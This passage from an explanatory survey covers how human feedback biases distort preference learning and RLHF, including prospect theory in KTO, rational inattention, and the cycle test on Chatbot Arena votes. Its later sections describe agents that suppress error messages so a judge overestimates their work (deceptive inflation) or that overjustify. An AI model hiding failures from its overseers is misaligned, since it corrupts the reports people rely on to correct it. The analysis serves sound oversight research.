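and everything beyond the horizon counts for nothing. Suppose a dental check-up costs 1 now and prevents a toothache worth 5 in six months. A person who plans three months ahead skips the check-up. A model that assumes full foresight and no discounting would infer that the toothache bothers them by less than 1, and an assistant built on that estimate might stop sending reminders.

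People also plan with wrong beliefs, like the colleague who drove to a closed bakery. In the formula, the person's own probabilities $\hat P(s' \mid s,a)$ replace the true ones:

$$\hat Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat P(s' \mid s,a)\,\hat V(s')$$

A commuter can walk home in 15 minutes or wait for a bus that makes the trip in 5 minutes. The commuter waits, expecting the bus in 5 minutes, but it comes in 20. The commuter expected to save 5 minutes but gets home 10 minutes later than by walking. Under a model that assumes accurate beliefs, the choice to wait implies a dislike of walking worth at least 10 minutes.

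A program that infers people's preferences can easily assume the wrong bias. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline. A program that attributed the delay to hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing for their own sake, and delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

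### Gains, losses and small chances

Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed from choices between gambles, changes two parts of the standard model. The first is the value of an outcome $z$, which depends on a reference point $z_0$ such as what the person already has or expects:

$$v(z) = \begin{cases} (z-z_0)^{\alpha} & \text{if } z \ge z_0 \\ -\ell\,(z_0-z)^{\alpha} & \text{if } z < z_0 \end{cases}$$

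*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports the median estimates from Tversky and Kahneman's experiments as $\alpha = 0.88$ and $\ell = 2.25$. The value of $\alpha$ means that sensitivity decreases with distance from the reference point, and the value of $\ell$ means that a loss hurts more than twice as much as an equal gain pleases. A \$30 refund has a value of 20 to a customer who expected nothing and −45 to one who expected \$60. A standard model whose only input is the refund cannot explain why one customer is pleased and the other complains.

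The second change is that decision weights replace probabilities. A common weighting function is

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\delta}}{\big(p^{\delta} + (1-p)^{\delta}\big)^{1/\delta}}$$

With $\delta = 0.6$, a 5% chance gets a weight of 13% and a 90% chance gets a weight of 70%. If there are several possible gains, the function applies to the chance of winning at least a given amount, so the extra weight goes to the extreme outcomes.

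*Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) uses the example of a gamble that wins \$100 with probability 80% and otherwise loses \$100. It pays \$60 on average, but most people would give it up for far less. The value function alone lowers the selling price to about \$30, and adding the weights with $\delta = 0.6$ lowers it to less than a dollar. Under a model that equates reward with money, a sale at \$30 would look like a mistake or a dislike of gambling. But the same value function predicts that this person will gamble to avoid a loss, preferring an even chance of losing \$100 to a certain loss of \$50, so an assistant that had inferred a dislike of gambling would predict this second choice incorrectly.

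### What survives of prospect theory in KTO

Ethayarajh and colleagues brought the value function into language-model training with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO). It needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on single answers, which companies can collect more cheaply than comparisons. As in DPO, the outcome is a log ratio of the trained and reference models' probabilities:

$$\rho(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

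The reference point $z_0$ is the average of $\rho$ over the trained model's own answers, which is the divergence $D_{KL}$ between the two policies. The value of an answer is then

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \ell_+\,\sigma\big(c\,(\rho - z_0)\big) & \text{for a thumbs-up} \\ \ell_-\,\sigma\big(c\,(z_0 - \rho)\big) & \text{for a thumbs-down} \end{cases}$$

where $c$ sets how quickly the value levels off. Training maximises the average value.

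| Prospect theory | KTO |
|---|---|
| Outcomes are sums of money | The outcome is a ratio of model probabilities, which no user sees |
| People judge from a reference point | Kept |
| Sensitivity fades away from the reference point | Kept, with a logistic curve in place of the power |
| Losses weigh 2.25 times as much as gains | Optional, and off by default |
| People misjudge probabilities | Left out |

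Because of its logistic curve, KTO nearly ignores examples that contradict what the model has learned. With equal weights, the gradient from an approved answer five units below the reference point is scaled by only 0.007, compared with 0.25 at the reference point. In DPO, the gradient from a pair whose chosen answer is five units behind is scaled by 0.99, close to the maximum of 1. KTO's behaviour reduces the harm from mislabelled examples, but it also makes the model learn less from correct ones that are difficult.

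Ethayarajh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the same data with several versions of the loss and tested it on mathematical word problems. KTO scored 53.5% and DPO 40.0%. KTO fell to 49.5% without the reference point and to 42.0% with a straight line in place of the curve. The shape of the loss therefore mattered, but loss aversion did not help. When losses weighed twice as much as gains, which is close to the human ratio, the score on a set of hard reasoning tasks dropped from 52.6% to 30.5%. The recommended settings give approved answers between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of rejected ones. They suggest giving rejected answers more weight only where avoiding harm matters most, as with toxic language.

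These results are weak evidence about human psychology. The feedback in that experiment was synthetic, so KTO cannot have done better by matching the loss aversion of human raters, and a maths test does not measure what people value. KTO beat DPO by a wider margin when people judged the answers than when a language model did, but Ethayarajh and colleagues write that the value function for money is "almost certainly different" from how people perceive the quality of text.

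Evans and colleagues model a bias in order to remove its effect, whereas KTO maximises the biased value. KTO has no formula for the probability of a thumbs-up given someone's reward. It has nevertheless become a common tool. *MR-Align* (2025) builds on it to make reasoning models more factual, and *SLIME* (2026) reviews it alongside DPO.

Liu and colleagues restore the weighting function, assuming that people misjudge the chances of a model's outputs in the same way as the chances of winning money. They adjust which tokens count in training accordingly, and prove that this adjustment includes, as a special case, the limit that popular reinforcement learning algorithms place on how much one token can change the policy in a single update. In tests on following instructions, training on fresh answers from the current model had produced win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as training on a fixed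 set. With the adjustment, the fixed set did equally well, provided that its answers were already likely under the reference model. But the method also worked on mathematics, where a program checks the answer and human perception plays no part, so the gain may come from steadier training rather than from modelling perception.

### Learning the bias from data

If nobody knows which biases a person has, a program could try to learn them. Shah and colleagues tested this with simulated demonstrators in small grid worlds. Some discounted hyperbolically, some were myopic, and some were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. They simulated each kind, and an optimal planner, with and without random noise.

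Armstrong and Mindermann had proved that observation alone cannot separate biases from values, so Shah and colleagues needed an extra assumption. In one version, they used 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards to train a neural network to predict the demonstrator's behaviour from the rewards. They then froze the network and searched for the rewards that would explain 1,000 new demonstrations. The other version used no known rewards. It started with a network trained to plan optimally, on the assumption that people are close to optimal.

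The score is the share of the best possible reward that a perfect planner earns when it uses the inferred rewards. The network averaged 90% with known rewards and 86% without them. The same kind of network scored 80% when it assumed Boltzmann choice and 67% when it assumed a perfect planner.

Learning the bias helped, but the network planned imprecisely. When the demonstrator was optimal, an exact planning formula scored 98% and the learned network 87%. The exact formula also scored 96% or more for four of the five biased demonstrators without noise, although it did not account for their biases. Shah and colleagues suggest that such results occur because a demonstrator who eventually reaches the best square reveals its location, which is nearly all a planner needs in these grids. With noisy demonstrators, the exact formula sometimes scored below 10%, so getting the noise wrong did more damage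 in this experiment than ignoring the biases.

Predicting the demonstrators' moves well also did not reliably mean inferring their rewards well. Without the optimal starting point, the network that learned planner and rewards together predicted moves in new grids better than any other version, but its inferred rewards scored under 3%.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) removed the imprecise planner and trained a network to predict rewards directly from behaviour. The network came close to the maximum score on the same grids. The method also worked for a simulated robot arm that had to pick up an object and place it somewhere. From gestures that only reached towards the goal, it learned a reward good enough to bring the object 82% of the way, compared with 90% with the true reward. The method needs many examples of behaviour with known rewards, and new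 behaviour must come from the same distribution. A simulator can easily supply such examples, but getting them from ordinary human life would require already knowing what people wanted.

### Mistakes that people repeat

The standard model treats each choice as a fresh draw, so it expects a person who errs today to do better tomorrow. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, assume that people choose a whole policy with noise and then stick to it:

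$$P(\pi) \propto e^{\beta J(\pi)}$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect. This single change covers habits, muscle memory and any other consistent error.

Suppose someone walks to work by route A four days in a row, although route B has a reward that is higher by 1. With $\beta = 1$, the standard model gives A a probability of 27% on the fifth day, the same as on the first. Suppose instead that 27% of people have a habit of taking A, 73% have a habit of taking B, and everyone follows their habit nine times in ten. After four days, this person almost certainly has the A habit, and the probability of A on the fifth day is 90%.

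An observer who does not know which route is better will also draw different conclusions about the walker's values under the two models. Starting from even odds, the observer becomes 98% sure that the walker prefers A under the standard model, but only 73% sure under the habit model, because four repetitions of one habit carry about as much information as a single choice. Likewise, a thousand comparisons from a rater who always clicks on the longer answer out of habit provide much less evidence than the Bradley–Terry formula assumes.

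Laidlaw and Dragan tested their model on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare soup together. The reward was known, so any failure to predict had to come from the model of how people choose. Standard Boltzmann choice predicted the players' moves no better than random guessing. The new model did almost as well as one trained on many recordings of people in the same kitchens, and it adapted to each player within a game of under three minutes. This is strong evidence against independent errors, at least in the three kitchens tested. Laidlaw and Dragan left it to future work to test whether the model is also better at recovering unknown rewards.

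### Errors as economies of thought

Resource rationality is the idea that people make the best use of limited time and mental effort. A resource-rational person picks the way of thinking $m$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid m] - \text{cost}(m)$$

Shah and colleagues describe the related view that many biases are shortcuts to reasonably good decisions, and they use a short planning horizon as their example. This view limits which biases a modeller should expect. If planning six months ahead takes effort worth 5 units and usually gains 4, a short horizon is sensible. If it usually gains 20, the same person should look further ahead. A model with a fixed short horizon predicts the same short-term planning in both cases.

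The principle's weak point is that a modeller who is free to choose any cost function can make almost any behaviour look optimal, so the function has to be based on separate evidence, such as how long people take to decide. The principle also suggests that a machine should not copy a shortcut that saves people effort if it can easily do the full calculation.

Other researchers build models from the shortcuts that people report. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, studied choices about which patient should receive a kidney. In earlier interviews, some participants had considered only whether a patient had any dependants and ignored the number. The model of Cousins and colleagues first edits each feature $x^{(i)}$ with a learned rule $h_i$, then compares the results, for instance with Bradley–Terry:

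$$P(x_1 \succ x_2) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \big[h_i(x_1^{(i)}) - h_i(x_2^{(i)})\big]\Big)$$

Suppose a participant prefers a patient with two dependants to one with none 73% of the time. A linear model adds 0.5 to the log odds for each dependant, so it predicts that the participant will choose a patient with four dependants over a patient with one 82% of the time. If the participant cares only whether a patient has any dependants, the true figure is 50%. Models that learn rules of this kind matched or beat the accuracy of earlier models, and a person can read the learned rules. However, the rules do not show why a participant follows them. A participant may ignore the number of dependants to save effort, or may think it wrong to count them.

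### Giving suspect comparisons less weight

A developer who can recognise a biased judgement may not need a formula for the bias. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, ask an AI judge for the probability $D$ that a bias influenced a comparison, and then set the rationality parameter for that comparison:

$$\beta = \sigma\big(m\,(\theta - D)\big)$$

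Here $\theta$ is the level of suspicion at which $\beta$ falls to one half, and $m$ sets how steeply it falls. In a classic case, psychologists described Linda as a former philosophy student concerned with social justice. Most people think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A rater who avoids this mistake keeps a high $\beta$, because the judge assesses the chosen answer as well as the question.

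When two answers have equal estimated rewards, a comparison between them shifts the estimated gap in proportion to its $\beta$. One sound comparison therefore outweighs three biased ones favoring the other answer if each biased comparison has a $\beta$ less than a third as large.

Horter and colleagues tested this on about 29,000 questions designed to trigger biases, where the biased answer won three out of four comparisons. The original language model answered 42% of the test questions correctly. Training with a fixed $\beta$ reduced this to about 2%, while training with the adjusted $\beta$ raised it to 68%. The improvement depended heavily on the judge's accuracy. The adjusted version beat the fixed one by over 80 percentage points on the 21 biases that the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, but by at most one point on the four where the judge was close to guessing.

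Horter and colleagues simulated the biased clicks, and every question had a correct answer. A comparison of two goldfish poems has no correct answer, so the judge might mistake an unusual taste for a bias. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism, and they defend the method only for errors that psychologists have documented well.

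### People who are still finding out what they like

Some choices look like mistakes because the person is experimenting. Suppose a new subscriber to a film service watches ten films from each of four genres, including thrillers and horror, then 20 more thrillers. A model that treats all 60 choices as reflecting settled tastes estimates the log odds of choosing a thriller over a horror film as log(30/10), or 1.10, even if the subscriber never wants to see another horror film.

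In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) analyse what an observer can infer in such cases. They first assume only that the learner's average loss per choice, compared with always picking the best option, shrinks towards zero. The observer can then find good options by assuming that the learner's latest choice is the best one. The total loss from this rule is at most slightly more than the learner's own. But no method can reliably recover how much the learner likes the other options, such as whether comedies were a close second for a subscriber who has settled on thrillers.

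An observer has a better chance of inferring the rewards if the learner makes Boltzmann choices based on estimates that gradually become accurate. Such a learner still occasionally picks the second-best option, and the observer can work out how much worse that option is from how often this happens. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an observer who knows the rationality parameter can recover the relative rewards by averaging past choices.

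### A catalogue without an end

An obvious objection to modelling biases is that there is always another bias to add, and every added parameter needs data. Schwarzer and colleagues note that real people show all the known biases at once, along with many that nobody has modelled yet. Their own alternative also needs a lot of data. In the robot task, it scored 0.02 out of 1 with 80 training tasks and 100 labelled observations per task. Reaching 0.78 took 1,280 tasks with 10,000 labels each, or 12.8 million labels.

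A feedback model can't include every bias, as the objection says, but it needs only those that affect the feedback at hand. Hyperbolic discounting matters a great deal for a service that learns from what people click on late at night, but hardly at all when a rater compares two finished answers on one screen, because the rater isn't waiting for either of them. One general assumption can also replace many special ones, as when Laidlaw and Dragan treat every habit alike. And in simulations by Chan, Critch and Dragan, a bias that the modeller understood sometimes made behaviour more informative than perfect rationality would have.

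Developers could also measure a bias in a task where they already know the reward, such as a game with cash prizes, and reuse that estimate when they infer values in other tasks. This saves data only if people have the same bias across tasks. Shah and colleagues, whose method relies on this assumption, call it a strong one because people probably use different rules of thumb for different tasks.

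## People as judges with limited attention and partial knowledge

Suppose a rater compares two programs that do the same job, and one of them has a security hole. The rater would care a great deal about the hole, but skims both programs and picks the one with tidier comments. The rater missed the difference, which can happen even to someone with stable preferences and an accurate view of risk. One family of models attributes the gap between feedback and values mainly to what the judge doesn't notice or can't see. The best reason to take these models seriously is that the problem should grow as AI systems improve, because longer and more expert work is harder to check.

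### Attention as a cost

Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, modelled people as acting on information that reaches them through a channel of limited capacity, like a phone line that can carry only so many words a minute. Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, applied the idea to choices from a list. Their example is a firm that decides how long to talk to job candidates and what to ask them before choosing whom to hire. In the model, a person starts with some beliefs, chooses what to find out, and then picks the option that looks best. The model subtracts an amount from the person's payoff for the information they gather.

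Let $\omega$ be the facts that matter for a comparison, such as which program has the hole, and let $\mu(\omega)$ be their probability in the rater's mind before reading. The rater's strategy $\pi(a \mid \omega)$ gives the probability of choosing answer $a$ when the facts are $\omega$, and $\bar\pi(a)$ is the average of that probability over all the possible facts. The rater maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r(a,\omega)] - \kappa\, I, \qquad I = \sum_{\omega,a} \mu(\omega)\,\pi(a \mid \omega)\,\log\frac{\pi(a \mid \omega)}{\bar\pi(a)}$$

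Here $\kappa$ is the penalty on attention. The mutual information $I$ measures how strongly the choice depends on the facts, so it is zero for a rater who clicks without looking.

At the best strategy, a slight shift of probability from one answer to another brings no net gain. This gives the condition

$$r(a,\omega) - \kappa \log\frac{\pi(a \mid \omega)}{\bar\pi(a)} = m(\omega)$$

where $m(\omega)$ is the same for every answer. Solving for $\pi$ and making the probabilities sum to 1 gives

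$$\pi(a \mid \omega) = \frac{\bar\pi(a)\,e^{r(a,\omega)/\kappa}}{\sum_b \bar\pi(b)\,e^{r(b,\omega)/\kappa}}$$

For two answers, the log odds are therefore

$$\log\frac{\pi(1 \mid \omega)}{\pi(0 \mid \omega)} = \log\frac{\bar\pi(1)}{\bar\pi(0)} + \frac{1}{\kappa}\big[r(1,\omega) - r(0,\omega)\big]$$

The first term is a default tendency to choose one answer regardless of the facts. If the two answers look alike beforehand, this term is zero and the formula becomes Boltzmann choice with $\beta = 1/\kappa$.

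Suppose a rater compares a long answer with a short one. The better answer is worth 1 more, each nat of information the rater takes in lowers their payoff by 1, and the rater knows from experience that the long answer is better 60% of the time. The rater's best strategy has a default of 0.93 in log-odds in favour of the long answer. With this strategy, the rater picks the long answer 87% of the time when it is better and 48% of the time when it is worse. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the votes from cases where the long answer is worse would give the two answers nearly equal scores, although the short answer is better by 1.

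If the long answer were better 75% of the time, the rater would do best to pick it every time without reading. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (2017) points out that the model therefore produces a consideration set, because people never choose some of the options.

Rational inattention gives the logistic formula another foundation, in which the randomness comes from what people leave unchecked. Matějka and McKay see this as an advantage because they find no clear economic or psychological reason why random tastes should follow a Gumbel distribution. The theory also avoids the problem of the red and blue buses. Commuters who know that both buses take equally long, even without knowing how long, ignore the second one, so adding it doesn't reduce the number who drive. As in the experiment with the pens, a new option can also make an existing one more popular, for example by making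 it worthwhile to find out something that also bears on the existing options.

### Hard because close, or hard because hidden

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, brought this theory to RLHF. In Xing's model, the log odds $\ell$ of choosing answer $i$ over answer $j$ are

$$\ell_{ij} = \eta_{ij} + \beta_{ij}\,(R_i - R_j)$$

where $R$ is the reward that the judge would assign after taking in everything relevant, $\eta$ is the default, and $\beta$ is attention. The default also includes effects of order, format and whatever catches the eye. Attention takes the place of the rationality parameter, but it can differ from one pair of answers to the next.

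| Comparison | True gap | Attention | Log odds | Votes for the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two poems of similar quality | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 55% |
| Two programs, one with a hidden security hole | 4 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 55% |

Xing says the two poems are hard to compare because they are close in quality, and the two programs because the difference between them is hidden. The Bradley–Terry model gives both pairs a score gap of 0.2, so a chatbot trained on these votes would learn that a security hole matters about as much as a slightly weaker rhyme.

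The formula is an assumption that the theory of rational inattention suggests but does not prove. The derivation gives the log odds for one particular set of facts, and averaging over many sets of facts need not produce the same form. Xing acknowledges this and treats the formula as a simplified description.

Still, there is good evidence that the multiplier varies between people. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true gap in closeness was known. The same gap changed the log odds of choosing the closer bar six times as much for the most sensitive participant as for the least sensitive one. Some of this variation may come from differences in eyesight rather than attention, and judging the angles of bars is very different from judging chatbot answers.

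### Three correct majorities and a wrong ranking

If attention were equal for all pairs and there were no defaults, Bradley–Terry would recover the true rewards multiplied by a constant, which does no harm to the ranking. Unequal attention can do real damage. In Xing's example, answers A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. There are no defaults, and attention is $\varepsilon$ for A against B, $\varepsilon/2$ for A against C and $5\varepsilon$ for B against C. Multiplying by the true gaps gives

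$$\ell_{AB} = \varepsilon, \qquad \ell_{AC} = \varepsilon, \qquad \ell_{BC} = 5\varepsilon$$

All three are positive, so every majority favours the better answer. Now fit Bradley–Terry to equal numbers of votes on each pair, with C's reward set to zero. When $\varepsilon$ is small, the logistic function is nearly a straight line, and the conditions for the best fit become

$$2r_A - r_B = 2\varepsilon, \qquad 2r_B - r_A = 4\varepsilon$$

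The solution is $r_A = 8\varepsilon/3$ and $r_B = 10\varepsilon/3$, which puts B above A.

The ranking stays wrong when $\varepsilon$ is larger. With $\varepsilon = 0.4$, the exact fit gives A a reward of 0.98 and B a reward of 1.11.

| Pair | True gap | Attention | Actual votes for the first | Fitted votes for the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A against C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% | 73% |
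| B against C | 1 | 2 | 88% | 75% |

Bradley–Terry chooses rewards that reproduce each answer's total number of wins. With 100 votes on each pair, A wins about 60 against B and 60 against C, or 120 in all. B wins only 40 against A but 88 against C, or 128 in all. B therefore gets a higher reward than A, because judges easily spot C's flaws next to B but often miss them next to A.

More votes of the same kind would only make the developer more confident in the wrong ranking, but a different mix of pairs would change the ranking. If the developer showed A against B twice as often as each of the other pairs, the fit would put A first. The learned reward therefore depends partly on which comparisons the developer collected.

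### A test for whether any reward fits

Xing gives a test for whether one number per answer can explain a set of votes exactly. Go round any cycle of answers and add up the log odds. In the example,

$$\ell_{AB} + \ell_{BC} + \ell_{CA} = 0.4 + 2 - 0.4 = 2$$

Rewards that fit exist if and only if this sum is zero for every cycle. If each log odds is a difference of rewards, the differences cancel around the cycle. Conversely, if every cycle sums to zero, we can give one answer a reward of zero and define every other answer's reward as the sum of the log odds along a path to it from the first. Any two paths to the same answer give the same total, so the definition is consistent. Taking the logarithm of the product rule for Luce's model, which Alós-Ferrer and Mihm discuss, gives this test.

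The choices of Tversky's students formed a cycle, but votes can also fail this test without one. For example, A can beat B, B can beat C and A can beat C, while the sizes of the three majorities are inconsistent with one another.

Passing the test doesn't prove that the rewards are right either. Suppose raters favour a confident tone by 1.5, whatever the content. This default is the difference between the two answers' scores for tone, so it cancels around every cycle. With attention of 1, a confident answer that is worse by 1 gets 62% of the votes against a modest one, and Bradley–Terry fits these votes perfectly by giving the worse answer the higher reward.

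### What votes alone cannot separate

A developer might hope to estimate attention and defaults along with the reward. Xing proved that this is impossible from votes alone. Take any rewards $v$ at all and any levels of attention, and set the defaults to

$$\eta_{ij} = \ell_{ij} - \beta_{ij}\,(v_i - v_j)$$

Putting these into the model gives back exactly the observed log odds, so the votes cannot count against $v$. For example, if 60% of raters choose A over B, the log odds are 0.41, and all of these explanations fit:

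| Attention | Default towards A | True gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | A better by 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 0 | A better by 4.1 |
| 1 | 1.41 | B better by 1 |

A larger network or a million more votes would not show which row is correct. A prior over rewards would favor one row, but only because of what the developer already believed. If the developer can rule out defaults, each majority shows which answer is better, though not by how much. In the example with A, B and C, counting the pairs each answer wins would have given the right ranking.

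Even when the developer knows the level of attention and there is no default, low attention is expensive. Suppose one answer is better by $\Delta$ and the developer wants to find out which, with a chance of error of at most $q$. Xing shows that the number of votes $n$ must satisfy

$$n \ge \frac{4\,(1-2q)^2}{\beta^2 \Delta^2}$$

With a gap of 1 and a 5% chance of error, at least 4 votes are needed when attention is 1, 324 when it is 0.1 and 32,400 when it is 0.01. When attention is weak, the number of votes needed grows with the inverse square of attention, because the share of votes is only about $\beta\Delta/4$ away from one half and the number needed to detect a shift grows with the inverse square of its size.

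If votes on a pair split evenly because nobody noticed the difference, each vote is close to a coin toss and gives almost no information about the reward. This matters when developers choose which pairs to ask about, because a common rule is to collect more votes on evenly split pairs, which are the most informative under Bradley–Terry.

The money would be better spent on making the difference easier to notice. *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) treats the effort of acquiring information as dependent on how clearly it is presented, and when that effort is zero, people choose as if fully informed. A developer could apply this idea by showing one group of raters the two programs as they are and another group the same programs with the differing lines highlighted. If 55% of the first group and 90% of the second prefer the same program, the difference was probably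 hidden rather than small, provided that the highlighting doesn't itself push raters towards one program. The time raters take is another source of evidence besides their votes.

### Votes from Chatbot Arena

Xing applied the cycle test to Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from two chatbots. The data contained 57,477 votes on 64 chatbots. Xing dropped ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes and kept the largest connected group, which left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 chatbots.

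The analysis splits the log odds into a part that one score per chatbot can produce and a cyclic remainder. The remainder made up 4.2% of the total weighted sum of squares. Noise would account for some of this, so Xing simulated the votes 2,000 times from a fitted Bradley–Terry model. The cyclic share averaged 2.5% in the simulations, and chance alone would produce a share of 4.2% or more less than 1% of the time (p = 0.008).

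That is fairly strong evidence against an exact Bradley–Terry model of these votes, but the departure is small. After a correction for noise, using a single score per chatbot loses about 0.0013 bits per vote, compared with the one bit in a fair coin toss. The result also depends on the treatment of ties, since counting each tie as half a win for both sides raises the p-value to 0.06.

The evidence that attention is the cause is much weaker. Xing warns that pooling votes across many prompts and people can produce cycles even when everyone pays attention, and that the website chose which pairs to show. The cyclic share was highest for coding prompts, at 8.1% against 4.5% expected from noise, as one would expect if code is hard to check. But that difference was not statistically significant, and mathematics showed no excess, though checking an answer there surely takes effort too. The test also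 compares whole chatbots, so it could easily miss a few pairs of answers with large hidden differences.

### Judges who see only part of what happened

More attention doesn't help if the evidence is not on the screen. An AI agent that installs software or searches the web does much of its work out of the user's sight, and the user then judges what is left to see. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model such a judge. Let $\xi$ be what the agent did, $G(\xi)$ its total reward and $o$ what the judge observed. The judge has a belief $B(\xi \mid o)$ about what happened and compares expected totals:

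$$P(o \succ o') = \sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\sum_\xi B(\xi \mid o)\,G(\xi) - \sum_\xi B(\xi \mid o')\,G(\xi)\Big]\Big)$$

A judge who sees only part of an agent's work fits the framework of Jeon and colleagues, with the judge's belief about what the agent did as the grounding function. If the developer assumes the judge saw everything, training rewards the agent for how good its work looks to the judge.

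In Lang and colleagues' main example, an agent installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, a toolkit for programming graphics cards. The judge sees only a log of messages. The agent can add a command that suppresses error messages, which the judge slightly dislikes. When the log mentions only the drivers, the judge thinks it equally likely that the agent stopped there and that it hid a failed CUDA installation.

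| What happened | What the log contains | True total | How it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | two successes | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA failed, error visible | a success and an error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | one success | −5 | −2 |
| The agent stopped after the drivers | one success | 1 | −2 |

With $\beta = 1$, the judge prefers the hidden failure to the visible one 88% of the time. A judge who knew the facts would prefer it 27% of the time. If the installation works half the time, an agent that leaves errors visible earns 3.5 on average, while one that hides them earns 3 but appears to earn 4.5. Training therefore favours hiding errors.

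Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the agent leads the judge to overestimate its performance more than the best policy would, and looks better as a result. In this example, it happens unless the judge thinks a hidden failure is more than 83% likely.

Too much suspicion causes a different problem. Suppose the installation works only one time in ten. The best policy is to stop after installing the drivers, which is worth 1. But to a judge who is 90% sure that a short log hides a failure, stopping appears to be worth −4.4. Trying to install CUDA with errors visible averages −2.5, so training favours an attempt that usually fails and whose only benefit is to show that the agent isn't hiding anything. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and compare it to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did, leaving no time to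 discuss what to do next.

They also proved that the trained policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both under three conditions: what the agent does fully determines what the judge sees, training picks a policy that is not truly the best, and the truly best policy does not look best to the judge. The same holds for direct preference optimisation. The theorem does not establish how often real training meets these conditions, but they are not far-fetched, since the judge in the example has consistent values and weighs the evidence sensibly.

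### When the true reward is still recoverable

Xing's result shows that votes need help from outside. Knowledge of what the judge believed can provide it. If the developer knows $B$, an error $G'$ in the learned totals goes undetected only if it averages to the same value under the judge's belief for everything the judge can see. Leaving aside a constant, that means

$$\sum_\xi B(\xi \mid o)\,G'(\xi) = 0 \quad \text{for every } o$$

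Suppose a person sees only part of what an AI did and judges its total reward by averaging over what they believe could have happened. Their comparisons can't reveal an error in the totals that averages to zero under those beliefs, whatever they observe. Lang and colleagues proved that, if the person's beliefs are known, unlimited comparisons identify the true totals, up to a constant, exactly when no error except zero has this property and can also arise from adding up rewards over steps.

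The CUDA example fails the test. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the developer can learn only the average value of the two cases from the votes. If the judge thinks the two cases are equally likely, the developer could add 100 to the reward for success with suppression and subtract 100 from the reward for success without it, and no votes would change. An agent trained on those rewards would always suppress error messages.

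In a second example, an agent installs Python and then perhaps NumPy, a Python library. By default, a successful NumPy installation leaves no message, so the log looks the same as if the agent had stopped after Python. Votes on this log again reveal only an average of the values of these two outcomes. But other logs involve the same steps, and votes on those logs together determine the value of stopping. The value of the silent success can then be calculated by subtraction.

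Lang and colleagues tested this with a simulated judge in four versions of the two examples. Standard training missed the best policy in all four. Training that used the judge's true beliefs found it in three, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck because the theory predicted that ambiguity would remain. They also proved that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs, which are unavoidable, lead to only small errors in the recovered totals.

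### Modelling what the judge believes

People don't hold a probability for every sequence of events that might lie behind a log. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore describe beliefs through features, such as whether a program works and whether it is secure. Let $f_k(\xi)$ be how much of feature $k$ the behaviour really has, $\hat f_k(o)$ how much the judge thinks it has, and $w_k$ how much the judge values it. Then

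$$\text{true total} = \sum_k w_k\,f_k(\xi), \qquad \text{judge's score} = \sum_k w_k\,\hat f_k(o)$$

The program learns $w$ from the scores and the believed features, then applies $w$ to the real features. In an early experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, and some raters approved when the hand was only hovering in front of the camera. A developer who knew what those raters believed could have treated their approval as approval of grasping.

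In one of Lang and Forré's examples, a judge overlooks a security hole in a program. Suppose, for illustration, that the judge gives the program a score of 1 because it works. If the judge has never noticed a hole in any program, the scores are consistent with any value for a hole, even a large positive one. Now suppose the judge notices a hole in a second working program and gives it a score of −3. Since working is worth 1, a hole must be worth −4, so the first program should also score −3. The developer has used the judge's own values to correct the judge's score. A developer who assumed that the judge saw everything would instead have contradictory scores for two programs with the same features.

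In general, the real features of any possible behaviour must be a weighted sum of the feature lists that the judge believed in while scoring. Roughly, judges may often overlook a flaw, but they must sometimes notice it, and in enough different combinations with other features. Knowledge about the judge's values can replace some of the data. In an example about a child's taste in stories, which has four features, the developer needs four suitable stories, or three if the developer already knows that the child values scariness and moral lessons by equal and opposite amounts.

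Lang and Forré proved that the developer can replace the judge's exact list of features with a richer model, if that model can express everything the true one can and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building it from the internal representations of a capable language model. One copy of the language model would process what really happened, and another would imitate the judge's understanding. The second could be instructed to think like a typical human evaluator, or it could be an earlier, less capable version. They call this imitation the most speculative part of the proposal, and they did not test it.

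The proposal is simplest when the judge lacks information rather than skill. In that case, the developer trains the reward model only on what the judge saw, such as the log, and then applies it to the full record of what the agent did. Standard training on the full record would treat the judge's approval as covering events the judge knew nothing about.

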